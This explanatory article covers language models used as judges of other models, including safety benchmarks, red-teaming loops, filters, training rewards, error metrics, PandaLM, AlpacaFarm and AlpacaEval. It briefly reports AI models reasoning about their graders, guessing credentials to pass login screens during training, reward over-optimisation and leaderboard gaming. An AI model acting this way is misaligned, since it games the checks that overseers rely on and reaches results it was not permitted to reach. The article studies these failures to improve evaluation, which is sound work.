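# Language models as judges of other models, and what this means for safety evaluation in critical fields

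## What does it mean for one language model to judge another?

A language model writes text in reply to text, and the companies that build such models need to know how good and how safe the replies are. A program can check some replies by comparing a multiple-choice answer with an answer key or running a piece of code to see whether it works. But most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A question about a toddler's fever, for example, has many acceptable replies and many dangerous ones. Since about 2023, developers and researchers have increasingly used a second language model, called a *model judge*, to grade such replies. The practice is often called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

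Older automatic methods count the words a reply shares with a reference answer written by a person, without accounting for meaning. "Give a toddler aspirin" and "Never give a toddler aspirin" differ by one word, but only the second is safe advice. Word matching can still be useful. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had thirteen judge models grade the answers of nine other models, and found that simply checking whether a reply contained the reference answer could rank the nine reasonably well. But they describe their own test as fairly sterile, and this check only works when there is a reference answer.

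People can grade for meaning, but they are slow and expensive. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) identified four reasons researchers give for using language models as judges, including scale and cost. For its *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 test sessions on each model it compared, and a judge model scored every session on several dozen kinds of behaviour. A person spending five minutes on each session would need more than eight working weeks per model, and some sessions contain dozens of conversations.

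### What goes in and what comes out

Chehbouni and colleagues, following an earlier survey, describe judging as a function that takes the format of the evaluation, the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, a reference answer. It can return a result (a score, a label or a ranking), an explanation of that result, and feedback on how to improve the graded item.

In practice the function is a prompt with blanks, which a program fills with the user's request and the model's answer. In a template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the surrounding text describes the judge as an expert evaluator, names three qualities to rate (helpfulness, accuracy and clarity), and requests step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10. The developer can add a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. *Explicit Reasoning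 Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists two other common additions: a few examples labeled with the correct verdict, and a *rubric*, or written list of criteria. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, uses rubrics written by physicians. The program then extracts the number from the judge's reply. Sometimes the reply contains no readable number, so the program also needs a rule for that case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts the handling of such cases as part of a judge's reliability.

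A judge's results depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. In one example from its system card, Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1, during training, reasoned about who or what would grade its work. Anthropic gave an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, a description of this behaviour and the full transcript, and asked for a yes or no. The instructions told Opus 4.8 to ignore cases where the task itself had mentioned the grading. Without that instruction, Opus 4.8 would have produced a different rate from the same transcripts.

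In *pointwise* judging, the judge gives a score or label to a single answer. In *pairwise* judging, it sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls pairwise evaluation the dominant format for LLM-based judges, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes it as central to preference collection. Pointwise scoring matters most where somebody needs an absolute verdict, as safety questions usually require. If two answers both explain how to make a nerve agent, both are unsafe, even if one is less clear. The formats can also be combined. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a method that trains a small judge partly on pairs and then uses it only on single answers.

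Developers also choose between prompting a general model and training a judge for the job. Opus 4.8, in the example above, is a general model given instructions. *FairJudge* (2026) lists PandaLM among the models that researchers trained as dedicated judges, whereas AlpacaFarm prompted general models to stand in for human raters. To train a judge, developers show it inputs with good verdicts, show it both a good and a bad verdict for each input, or reward it when its verdict matches a known answer. A trained judge can be small and cheap to run, and its owner can keep it unchanged for years. It may also be narrow. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested the trained judge Prometheus 2, among others, and concluded that most specialised models are too limited to serve as general-purpose judges.

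### Where safety work uses judges

A *safety judge* is a model judge that decides whether an output is harmful or breaks a safety rule. Four kinds of safety work depend on such judges, and a wrong verdict causes different harm in each.

**Benchmarks** are fixed sets of test requests. In November 2024, *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, reported results for 24 prominent models on five benchmarks, because developers had been reporting safety results on narrow and differing selections of tests. One benchmark, a test of social bias, is multiple choice. A language model scored the answers in the other four, which include HarmBench (requests for help with harmful acts) and XSTest (a mix of safe and unsafe requests, which also tests whether models refuse too much). A year later the Future of Life Institute used the scores to compare companies in *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025).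 OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.98 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.97. A judge could reverse that order by misreading one more answer in every hundred for one model than for the other. On HarmBench, the scores ran from 0.98 for GPT-5 down to 0.40 for xAI's Grok-4, and ordinary judge error is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

Scores on the same benchmark can come from different judges. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* entry, the HELM version sends each harmful request directly and grades the responses with its own safety classifier, while the original applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a classifier built on the older model Llama-2-13B. Developers also change their judges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards.

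Companies use these numbers to make decisions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards accompany it, and what the next round of safety training should address. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a separate model that grades whether Grok 4.20 assisted with or refused several thousand rule-breaking prompts in six languages. The Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card draws a central alignment finding from the 4,100 sessions, that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5. The judge was Mythos 5, the direct predecessor of the model under test, which raises the question of *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour outputs from itself or related models. Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models, since the absolute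 values depend on which scenarios the testers wrote.

**Automated red-teaming** searches for inputs that produce harm. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer for harm, and the attacker uses the score to write a better prompt. When the judge misses a harmful answer, the developer misses a weakness it could have fixed. A single false alarm matters less, but false alarms add up. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model facing *n* attacks passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, a model that gives only safe answers would still fail a 100-attack test with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

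**Filters** judge live traffic. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes layers of defence: the model's trained refusals, then classifiers around the model, then detection after the fact. For coding agents, the company also runs Auto-review, a protocol in which a second model checks certain commands and blocks any it finds unsafe. A filter's mistakes can either let harm through or stop someone doing legitimate work, and developers accept a good deal of the second kind. Fable 5.1 was released with filters that Anthropic expected to block some benign requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, again reports a temporarily wider safety margin while the company works to reduce false positives.

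The fourth use is **training rewards**. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common, so the model learns from any grading errors. Anthropic found an example in the training of Mythos 5.1, though the fault was in the task design, not a model judge. Some computer tasks opened on a login screen and supplied no password, and the scoring favoured attempts that got past it anyway. In a later test using such screens, every production Claude model tried to guess credentials in 100% of runs. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments, flagged about half as rewarding or allowing such shortcuts, and removed them from future training until it could improve them. A lenient or exploitable model judge would reinforce bad behaviour in the same way.

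### Measuring a judge's errors

*Meta-evaluation* tests the judge itself by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, usually from people. In medicine or law, those people should be qualified specialists, and their labels form an *expert reference*.

The obvious measure, agreement (the share of cases where judge and reference give the same verdict), can be badly misleading. If 10 of 100 answers are unsafe and a judge calls all 100 safe, it agrees with the reference 90% of the time but misses all 10 unsafe answers.

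*Kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often the reference and the judge use each label. The reference label is "safe" in 90% of cases and the judge's label is "safe" in 100%, so they would match by chance in 0.9 × 1.0 = 90% of cases. The observed agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

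The remaining measures separate the two kinds of mistake. The *false negative rate* is the share of unsafe answers that the judge calls safe, here 10 out of 10. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe answers that it calls unsafe, here none. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are unsafe. A second judge flags 15 of the same 100 answers, 8 of which are unsafe.

| | Calls everything safe | Flags 15, of which 8 are unsafe |
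|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.59 |
| False negative rate | 100% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 7.8% |
| Precision | undefined (no flags) | 53% |

A useless judge and one that finds most of the danger can differ by only one point in percent agreement. Thakur and colleagues found a similar problem in real data, where judges with high percent agreement could still assign very different scores to the models they graded. Only the best and largest of the thirteen judges aligned reasonably well with people, and even their scores differed from human scores by up to 5 points.

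If the 100 answers were replies to 100 attacks, we could also calculate an *attack success rate* from each judge's verdicts. This is the share of harmful requests for which an attack counts as producing a harmful answer. The rate would be 0% with the first judge and 15% with the second, while the true rate is 10%.

A judge that does reasonably well on a benchmark can be unusable as a filter, because its precision falls when unsafe outputs are rarer. Suppose the second judge screened live traffic where one request in a thousand leads to an unsafe output, and its error rates stayed the same. Out of 100,000 outputs, it would catch 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 7,800 safe ones, so its precision would fall from 53% to about 1%.

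Some judges return a number instead of a label, and the developer then picks the cut-off above which an output counts as unsafe. A lower cut-off misses fewer unsafe outputs but raises more false alarms. The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarizes the judge's performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that a random unsafe output scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, as does giving every output the same score.

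### Reliability and validity

The judge that calls everything safe will give the same verdicts tomorrow, and two copies of it will agree on every case. In measurement theory, which Chehbouni and colleagues borrow from the social sciences, this judge is perfectly *reliable* because its verdicts are consistent. It is not *valid*, because the verdicts do not track what they are supposed to measure. Its error is systematic, which damages validity, whereas random error would damage reliability.

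Reliability is easier to test because testing it doesn't require correct answers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore first checks whether a judge measures consistently, and compares it with people only if it does. This order makes sense as long as evaluators don't stop after the first step. Adding more judges doesn't replace the comparison with people, because judges that make the same mistakes will agree with each other even when they are wrong. For this reason, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also measures how strongly judges' errors correlate.

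Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested the two properties separately by making small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others, identified by human annotators, made the claim overreach its evidence, so the verdict should have changed. With cut-offs set to make the judges comparably steady, seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed it on only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. They were better at detecting that a claim covered more situations than that it had lost a hedge or a condition. The test did not involve safety, so the 31.9% does not carry over to safety judges, but the type of edit is relevant to them. Deleting "unless you take blood thinners" from a piece of medical advice barely changes the text but may make the advice dangerous.

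The usual evidence that a judge is valid is its agreement with human labels, and this evidence is only as good as the labels. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers had used SummEval, a set of human-graded summaries that often serves to validate judges. The original raters compared five summaries at once on a scale from 1 to 5. Later papers asked judges for scores from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, and some changed or dropped the definition of fluency, so the judges were no longer doing the same task as the human raters.

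A further problem is that labels can partly be predicted from surface features of the answers, such as length. In five public sets of labels, Chen and colleagues found that a simple predictor using only such features reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels when it saw the answers in pairs. On the human votes of MT-Bench, a standard test set for judges, it reached 67.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing between two answers. A judge's agreement with human labels therefore means little until someone has checked how well a predictor that ignores the content does on the same set.

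## How do PandaLM and AlpacaFarm work, and what did they show?

In 2023, a small research group could download a language model and turn it into a chatbot by *instruction tuning*, which is further training on requests paired with good replies. Comparing versions of the chatbot was harder, because people had to read the answers side by side for every version. Two projects from that year used language models to make these comparisons instead. PandaLM is a judge model trained to pick the better of two answers. AlpacaFarm is a simulator in which prompted models stand in for the crowdworkers whose preferences are used to train a chatbot.

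The practical case for both PandaLM and AlpacaFarm is strong. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $242 to compare one model's answers with a reference model's on 805 requests. Their simulated annotators cost about $12 per thousand comparisons, so the same job costs less than $10. A group testing twenty versions of a model would save more than $4,600 and could try new ideas the same day.

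Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, gave two further reasons for using a judge that anyone can download and keep. Using a company's model means sending data outside the group's own computers. The company may also change the model without publishing what it changed, so a comparison run in March may come out differently in June. Human ratings aren't very repeatable either. In AlpacaFarm, a single crowdworker matched the majority vote of three others only 66% of the time.

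### PandaLM: a judge trained for one job

Wang and colleagues started with the 52,000 instructions used to train Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned chatbot from Stanford. Five open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered instructions from this set. The researchers paired the answers and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for a verdict (first better, second better or tie), a short reason, and its own reference answer. In one case, the task is to give an example of qualitative data. One answer is customer feedback and the other is a customer review, and the verdict is a tie because both are correct and similar.

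GPT-3.5's verdicts sometimes depended on which answer came first, so the researchers discarded every pair whose verdict changed when they swapped the answers. They trained LLaMA, Meta's open model, on the remaining roughly 300,000 examples to write its own verdicts, reasons and reference answers.

PandaLM judged more accurately when its training data included reasons for the verdicts. A version trained on verdicts alone reached an accuracy of 0.473 against human labels, compared with 0.593 for the full version. A judge that always picked the second answer would have had about the same accuracy as the verdict-only version, because the second answer was better in 472 of the 999 test pairs. PandaLM writes its verdict before its reason, so the written reason can't affect the verdict, and the benefit must come from what the model learned in training.

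Three trained annotators from an annotation company independently labeled each test pair. GPT-3.5 reached an accuracy of 0.630 on these pairs and GPT-4 reached 0.665. The 7-billion-parameter PandaLM scored 0.593, below GPT-3.5, which had supplied its training labels. A 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.669. Its lead over GPT-4, four pairs in a thousand, is too small to establish that it is better, but matching GPT-4 with labels from the weaker GPT-3.5 is a real achievement.

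Wang and colleagues also report that the 70-billion version has a larger lead over GPT-4 on F1 (0.692 against 0.618), a score that combines precision with recall, the share of cases found. That comparison is probably unsound, because the two models' averages seem to come from different formulas. When an average weights each verdict by how common it is, recall must equal accuracy. The two are equal for the 70-billion version but differ for GPT-4.

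The researchers then used the 7-billion-parameter judge to choose training settings, as they had intended. Most groups at the time copied Alpaca's settings. Wang and colleagues tried 80 combinations for each of the five models: five training lengths, four learning rates (how far each training step moves the model), two optimisers and two schedules. They split the 80 into four blocks of 20, used PandaLM to find a winner in each block, and compared the four winners. Human raters then used 170 instructions to compare each model tuned with PandaLM's choice against the same model tuned with Alpaca's settings. All five models improved, with raters preferring PandaLM's version on an average of 79.8 instructions and Alpaca's on 25.2, and calling the rest ties.

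This is good evidence that the judge was useful, but we can't tell from it how good the judge had to be. Alpaca's settings may have suited some of these models badly, in which case even a crude search would have found something better. At least for LLaMA, choosing the version that best predicts text, instead of using the judge, would have favoured Alpaca's settings, which people liked less.

The gains were also mostly in how people judged the answers. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest average improvement was 1.5 percentage points, and two of the five models got slightly worse.

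### AlpacaFarm: simulating the crowd

AlpacaFarm has a different aim. Many chatbots learn from human preferences in stages. A tuned model writes two answers to each of many requests, and a person picks the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those picks by giving each answer a score *r*, such that

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Developers then use the scores to improve the chatbot. The simplest method, *best-of-n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A more complex method, PPO, trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Researchers wanted to compare such methods without paying people to judge new answers each time.

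Dubois and colleagues replaced human annotators with 13 simulated ones, using five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format and in the examples they included, and one GPT-4 prompt explicitly favoured long answers while another favoured short ones. For training data, they also flipped 25% of the verdicts at random to imitate people's inconsistency. For evaluation, they left out the flips and measured a *win rate*, the share of 805 instructions on which the annotators preferred a model's answer to Davinci003's.

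These evaluation annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a held-out crowdworker. AlpacaFarm's most useful test covered the whole process. AlpacaFarm trained models on simulated preferences and ranked them by simulated win rate. Separately, it trained models with the same methods on human preferences and had people rank them.

| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
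|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Tuned on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Tuned on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The rank correlation between the two processes was 0.98, where 1 means the same order throughout. Two pairs of neighbours changed places. People preferred the model tuned on 10,000 examples to the one tuned on 52,000, and they preferred PPO to ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues consider neither reversal a major mistake, partly because nobody would expect a 7-billion-parameter model to beat ChatGPT by much. (They had limited ChatGPT to short answers.)

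The 0.98 correlation is partly due to easy cases, since almost any judge would rank GPT-4 above an untuned LLaMA. Among only the models that the researchers trained themselves, the correlation is 0.94. One swapped pair among six methods produces that figure, so it is based on few comparisons.

The simulated and human win rates agree less closely than the rankings do. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored about nine points higher with simulated annotators than with people. ChatGPT led PPO by almost 15 points in the simulated results, while people put PPO two points ahead. Some of this may be self-preference, since the simulated annotators all used OpenAI models, and Dubois and colleagues found that such annotators favoured answers from the model they ran on.

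How can a judge that disagrees with people on a third of the pairs rank models so well? Suppose people prefer model A's answers to model B's on a share *p* of requests, and the judge matches people with probability *a*, whichever model wrote the better answer. Ignoring ties, the judge's win rate for A is

w = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p) = ½ + (2a − 1)(p − ½)

With *a* = 0.65 and *p* = 0.60, this gives 0.53. The judge shrinks A's lead from ten points to three, but A is still ahead, and with enough requests the lead will be detectable. This also explains why a judge with only 59% accuracy could guide PandaLM's search, and why flipping verdicts at random doesn't change a ranking.

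The calculation assumes that the errors don't favour either model. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that grew out of AlpacaFarm, has data showing how much this assumption matters. Its developers measured how often various judges agreed with the majority of crowdworkers, and how well their rankings of nine models correlated with the human ranking.

| Judge | Agreement with human majority | Rank correlation |
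|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| One crowdworker | 65.7% | 1.00 (by definition) |
| Always pick the longer answer | 62.2% | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 0.72 |

The rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with people more often than ChatGPT did, but it ranked the models far worse, with a correlation of 0.27 compared with ChatGPT's 0.72. Its errors all favour models that write longer answers, so they don't cancel out. The developers point out that nine models are too few for precise correlations, but the difference here is large.

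### Over-optimisation

A reward model's score is only an estimate of how much people would like an answer. If a developer draws 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will probably be good. If the developer draws a thousand, the top answer is more likely to be one whose score is much too high, because there are more chances for the reward model to make a large mistake. Past some point, the reward score keeps rising while human preference falls, which is called *over-optimisation*. It can also happen with PPO, which raises the score by training the model instead of sampling many answers.

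Dubois and colleagues looked for this effect under three sources of preferences. With human preferences and with AlpacaFarm's noisy pool of annotators, win rates rose at first and then fell as training or sampling pushed the reward score higher. With a single GPT-4 prompt, they kept rising. PPO had a higher win rate than best-of-1,024 with human preferences, 55.1% to 50.7%, but a researcher relying only on the single GPT-4 prompt would have concluded that best-of-1,024 easily beats PPO and that more optimisation is always better.

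The likely reason is that GPT-4 was too consistent. The researchers measured how often one verdict differed from the majority of the same source's other verdicts on the same pair. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.1 for the GPT-4 prompt. Consistent preferences are easy for a reward model to learn, so it makes fewer mistakes that training can exploit. GPT-4 also supplied both the training preferences and the final grades in that experiment, so the curve would have kept rising even if people had started to like the answers less.

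The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. When the researchers removed the random flips, over-optimisation disappeared, even with all 13 annotators. But they had chosen the 25% flip rate because it was the smallest they tried that produced the effect (17.5% did not). The experiment shows that noisy labels can cause over-optimisation in a simulator, but not that noise is the main cause when the labels come from people, who may also share preferences that a model can exploit.

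The noisy pool's realism made it the best judge for studying a training method but a poor judge to train on. PPO training on its preferences produced a model with a human win rate of 43%, slightly below the 44% it started from. Training on preferences from the single GPT-4 prompt raised the win rate to 50%, and training on human preferences raised it to 55%.

People and simulated annotators both tended to prefer longer answers, and the models learned to write them. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model replied in one sentence that the German people did. After PPO on simulated preferences, the model wrote a long history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium", which never happened. Dubois and colleagues write that they don't know whether their training improved faithfulness or knowledge.

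So when a safety judge provides the training reward, a rising score is weak evidence that the model is getting safer. Developers need people to label answers from the current version of the model during training, because the answers that the judge wrongly scores highly may not have existed when they first tested it.

### How much of this supports judging safety?

Neither project set out to measure safety, and neither included harm in its annotation criteria. Wang and colleagues had their annotators consider correctness, clarity, conciseness, comprehensiveness, formality and whether the answer followed the instruction. Under AlpacaFarm's guidelines, crowdworkers judged whether a response was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they liked better. A 65% agreement rate on these criteria is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would recognise a dangerous answer.

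PandaLM's tests in law and biomedicine look more relevant. They used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and from two biomedical collections, PubMedQA and BioASQ. The chatbots Vicuna and Alpaca wrote the answers.

| Test | PandaLM-7B | PandaLM-70B |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 0.472 | 0.660 |
| PubMedQA | 0.615 | 0.769 |
| BioASQ | 0.515 | 0.773 |

The figures in the table show how often PandaLM gave the same verdict as GPT-4, not how often it agreed with lawyers or doctors. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard for lack of time. If GPT-4 preferred a medically wrong answer, PandaLM had to prefer it too to be scored as correct. On ordinary requests, GPT-4 had matched the human labels only 66% of the time.

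The researchers ran a human check on 30 BioASQ items. They report that PandaLM and GPT-4 both tended to favour Vicuna, but they give no agreement rate for individual items and don't say whether the people who did the check had biomedical training. Even with those details, 30 items would be too few to settle much. If a judge matched experts on 24 of them, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

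PandaLM's main test set has a related weakness. The researchers started with about 2,500 pairs and kept 1,000, removing those on which annotators strongly disagreed because, they explain, such pairs require additional knowledge or information that is hard to obtain. This filter makes sense for getting clean labels of general quality, but in medicine or law, the answers that require additional knowledge are the ones where a safety judge matters most. For example, the filter would tend to remove a dosage that looks reasonable to a layperson but alarming to a pharmacist. The high agreement among PandaLM's annotators (kappas of 0.85 to 0.88) was therefore measured on the easier part of the original data.

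AlpacaFarm has a similar gap. To check that its 805 instructions resembled real use, Dubois and colleagues compared win rates on them with win rates on 200 requests from users of a public Alpaca demo, and the two matched closely (r² = 0.97). But the researchers had selected those 200 by hand, leaving out personal information, questions about the chatbot itself, and toxic or unsafe questions. The match is therefore evidence that the instructions represent everyday requests, but not that they represent the requests a safety evaluation would use.

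The human labels came from 16 crowdworkers, whom the researchers chose from 34 because they agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 70% of the time. During the project, the researchers also removed one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. This was probably the right decision, since guessing between two options would produce the same rate. But the practice is risky in specialist fields. If researchers use agreement with GPT-4 to help decide which people are reliable, the measured agreement between GPT-4 and people will rise, and an expert who sees a danger that GPT-4 misses could look unreliable.

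AlpacaFarm also assumes that the judge is much more capable than the models it grades. This held in 2023, when GPT-4 graded 7-billion-parameter models. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that it will not hold for anyone building a state-of-the-art model. One example is Anthropic's use of Mythos 5 to grade its successor, Mythos 5.1.

Finally, a mediocre judge can be good enough to rank models because its errors cancel out over many answers, but this works much less well when the answers being counted are rare. If one model gives harmful answers to 2% of attacks and another to 4%, a judge that is wrong at random 35% of the time would report rates of about 35.6% and 36.2%. Reliably detecting that 0.6-point difference would take tens of thousands of attacks. A real safety judge should do better than 65% on clear cases, but even a good judge's errors can't cancel out when it has to decide whether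 to block a single answer.

The method of AlpacaFarm's end-to-end test does carry over to safety evaluation. A developer could train several models using a safety judge, train matching models using expert labels, and check whether specialists rank the two sets in the same order. That would be expensive, but it would test the decision the judge is meant to inform.

### MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

Other researchers soon developed both approaches further. *FairJudge* lists the trained judges Prometheus, Auto-J and the multilingual M-Prometheus among PandaLM's successors. Two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, made prompted judges better known.

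For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from roleplay to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time, while they agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result became a standard argument for using models as judges.

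The 85% figure covers only cases in which neither GPT-4 nor the human judge called a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. Leaving out ties removed more than a third of the comparisons, including many of the hard ones. With ties included, people agreed with each other only 63% of the time, and GPT-4 did about as well, agreeing with them 66% of the time (guessing would give 33%).

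Agreement also rose from about 70% when the models were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. Developers choosing between two strong candidates for release can expect agreement near the low end of that range.

GPT-4 had trouble with correctness as well. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. In at least one of these, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answer it was judging misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference, failures fell to 3 of 20. Zheng and colleagues write that their study "largely neglects safety". They expect similar methods to work for harmlessness with a different prompt, but didn't test this.

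Later results were less favorable. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark of harder pairs, a judge using the newer GPT-4o was right only 56.6% of the time, even though its prompt asked it to write its own answer first. By April 2024, MT-Bench could no longer reliably tell the best models apart. LMSYS (2024), the group behind it, examined 20 top models and found that MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of pairs with 95% confidence. Its rank correlation with the human rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, was still 91.3%, so a benchmark can evidently have a high rank correlation without being able to distinguish similar models.

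AlpacaEval uses AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions but replaces the pool of simulated annotators with a single GPT-4-based judge. After it became a public leaderboard, developers could move up by making their models wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by asking one GPT-4 model to be either concise or detailed. Its win rate against its own normal answers, which score 50% by definition, was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed.

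Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. They fit a model of the judge's verdicts with three parts:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(model quality + length effect + instruction difficulty)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The length effect grows with the difference in length but levels off, since the thousandth extra word matters less than the hundredth. After estimating all three parts, they set the length effect to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, if a model's quality contributes 0.2 and its extra length 0.6, its win rate falls from 69% to 55%.

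With the correction, the GPT-4 model's range narrowed to 41.9%–51.6%. Correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the increase was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The correction also created a new way to cheat. When the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the win rate was only 3.7% without the correction but 25.9% with it, because the method treated the poor results as an effect of length. An added safeguard lowered the corrected figure to 12.2%.

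The same method can correct for other biases, such as a preference for lists, but only if someone has identified the bias and can measure it in the text. This seriously limits its use in safety evaluation. For example, if a judge model rates medical advice too highly because it sounds confident, counting words will not reveal that bias.

Human rankings also have problems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing on Chatbot Arena, selective reporting of scores, and unequal access to its data, all of which could help some companies climb the rankings. A 0.98 correlation with Arena is therefore informative only to the extent that Arena's rankings are reliable.

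AlpacaEval's developers recommend the tool for quick comparisons during model development and advise against using it for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model. They also note on the leaderboard page that it does not evaluate the safety of any model.

By late 2026, the AlpacaEval leaderboard is mostly of historical interest. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the leaderboard was last officially updated on December 27, 2024, so it contains no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. The top entry, with a corrected win rate of 86.46%, is a "null model" that researchers submitted to show that the benchmark can be gamed. In August 2025, the software gained an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge, but its scores aren't comparable with the published ones.

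The EvalEval Coalition (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

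## What sways a judge besides the content of an answer?

Length is one of several features that can change a judge's verdict while the content of the answer stays the same. To test for such a bias, researchers change one feature of an answer and count how many verdicts change. Some verdicts change even when a judge sees the same input twice, so a careful test subtracts those. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call the remainder the *excess*:

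excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on a simple repeat

If swapping two answers changes 12% of verdicts and repeating the request changes 3%, the excess is 9%.

### Order of presentation

If a judge has no position bias and sees every pair of answers in both orders, the answer shown first should win half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested this for 21 judges on MT-Bench, with built-in reasoning switched off in the models that have it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from half and Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 away, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased judge in the study, but it was also almost perfectly repeatable, with a test-retest score of 0.992, so its consistency did not make its judgments valid.

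How much the order of answers affects a verdict depends on the task as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points off on MT-Bench. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose whichever answer came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that when four judges had to choose a winner, swapping the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

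One proposed cause of position bias is that language models pay more attention to earlier text. This can't be the whole explanation, since some judges favour the second answer. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Safety comparisons produce many such pairs, because two well-trained models will both refuse most harmful requests.

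The usual remedy, used for MT-Bench, is to count conflicting verdicts from the two orders as a tie. Soumik (2026), in a second paper titled *Judging the Judges*, tried this with five judges. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, agreement fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points. But LLMBar always has a right answer, so every tie counted as an error. If ties had earned half credit, swapping the order would have left agreement roughly unchanged. Averaging both orders is therefore sensible for ranking models. If the verdict on a single answer matters, a conflict is a good reason to ask a person.

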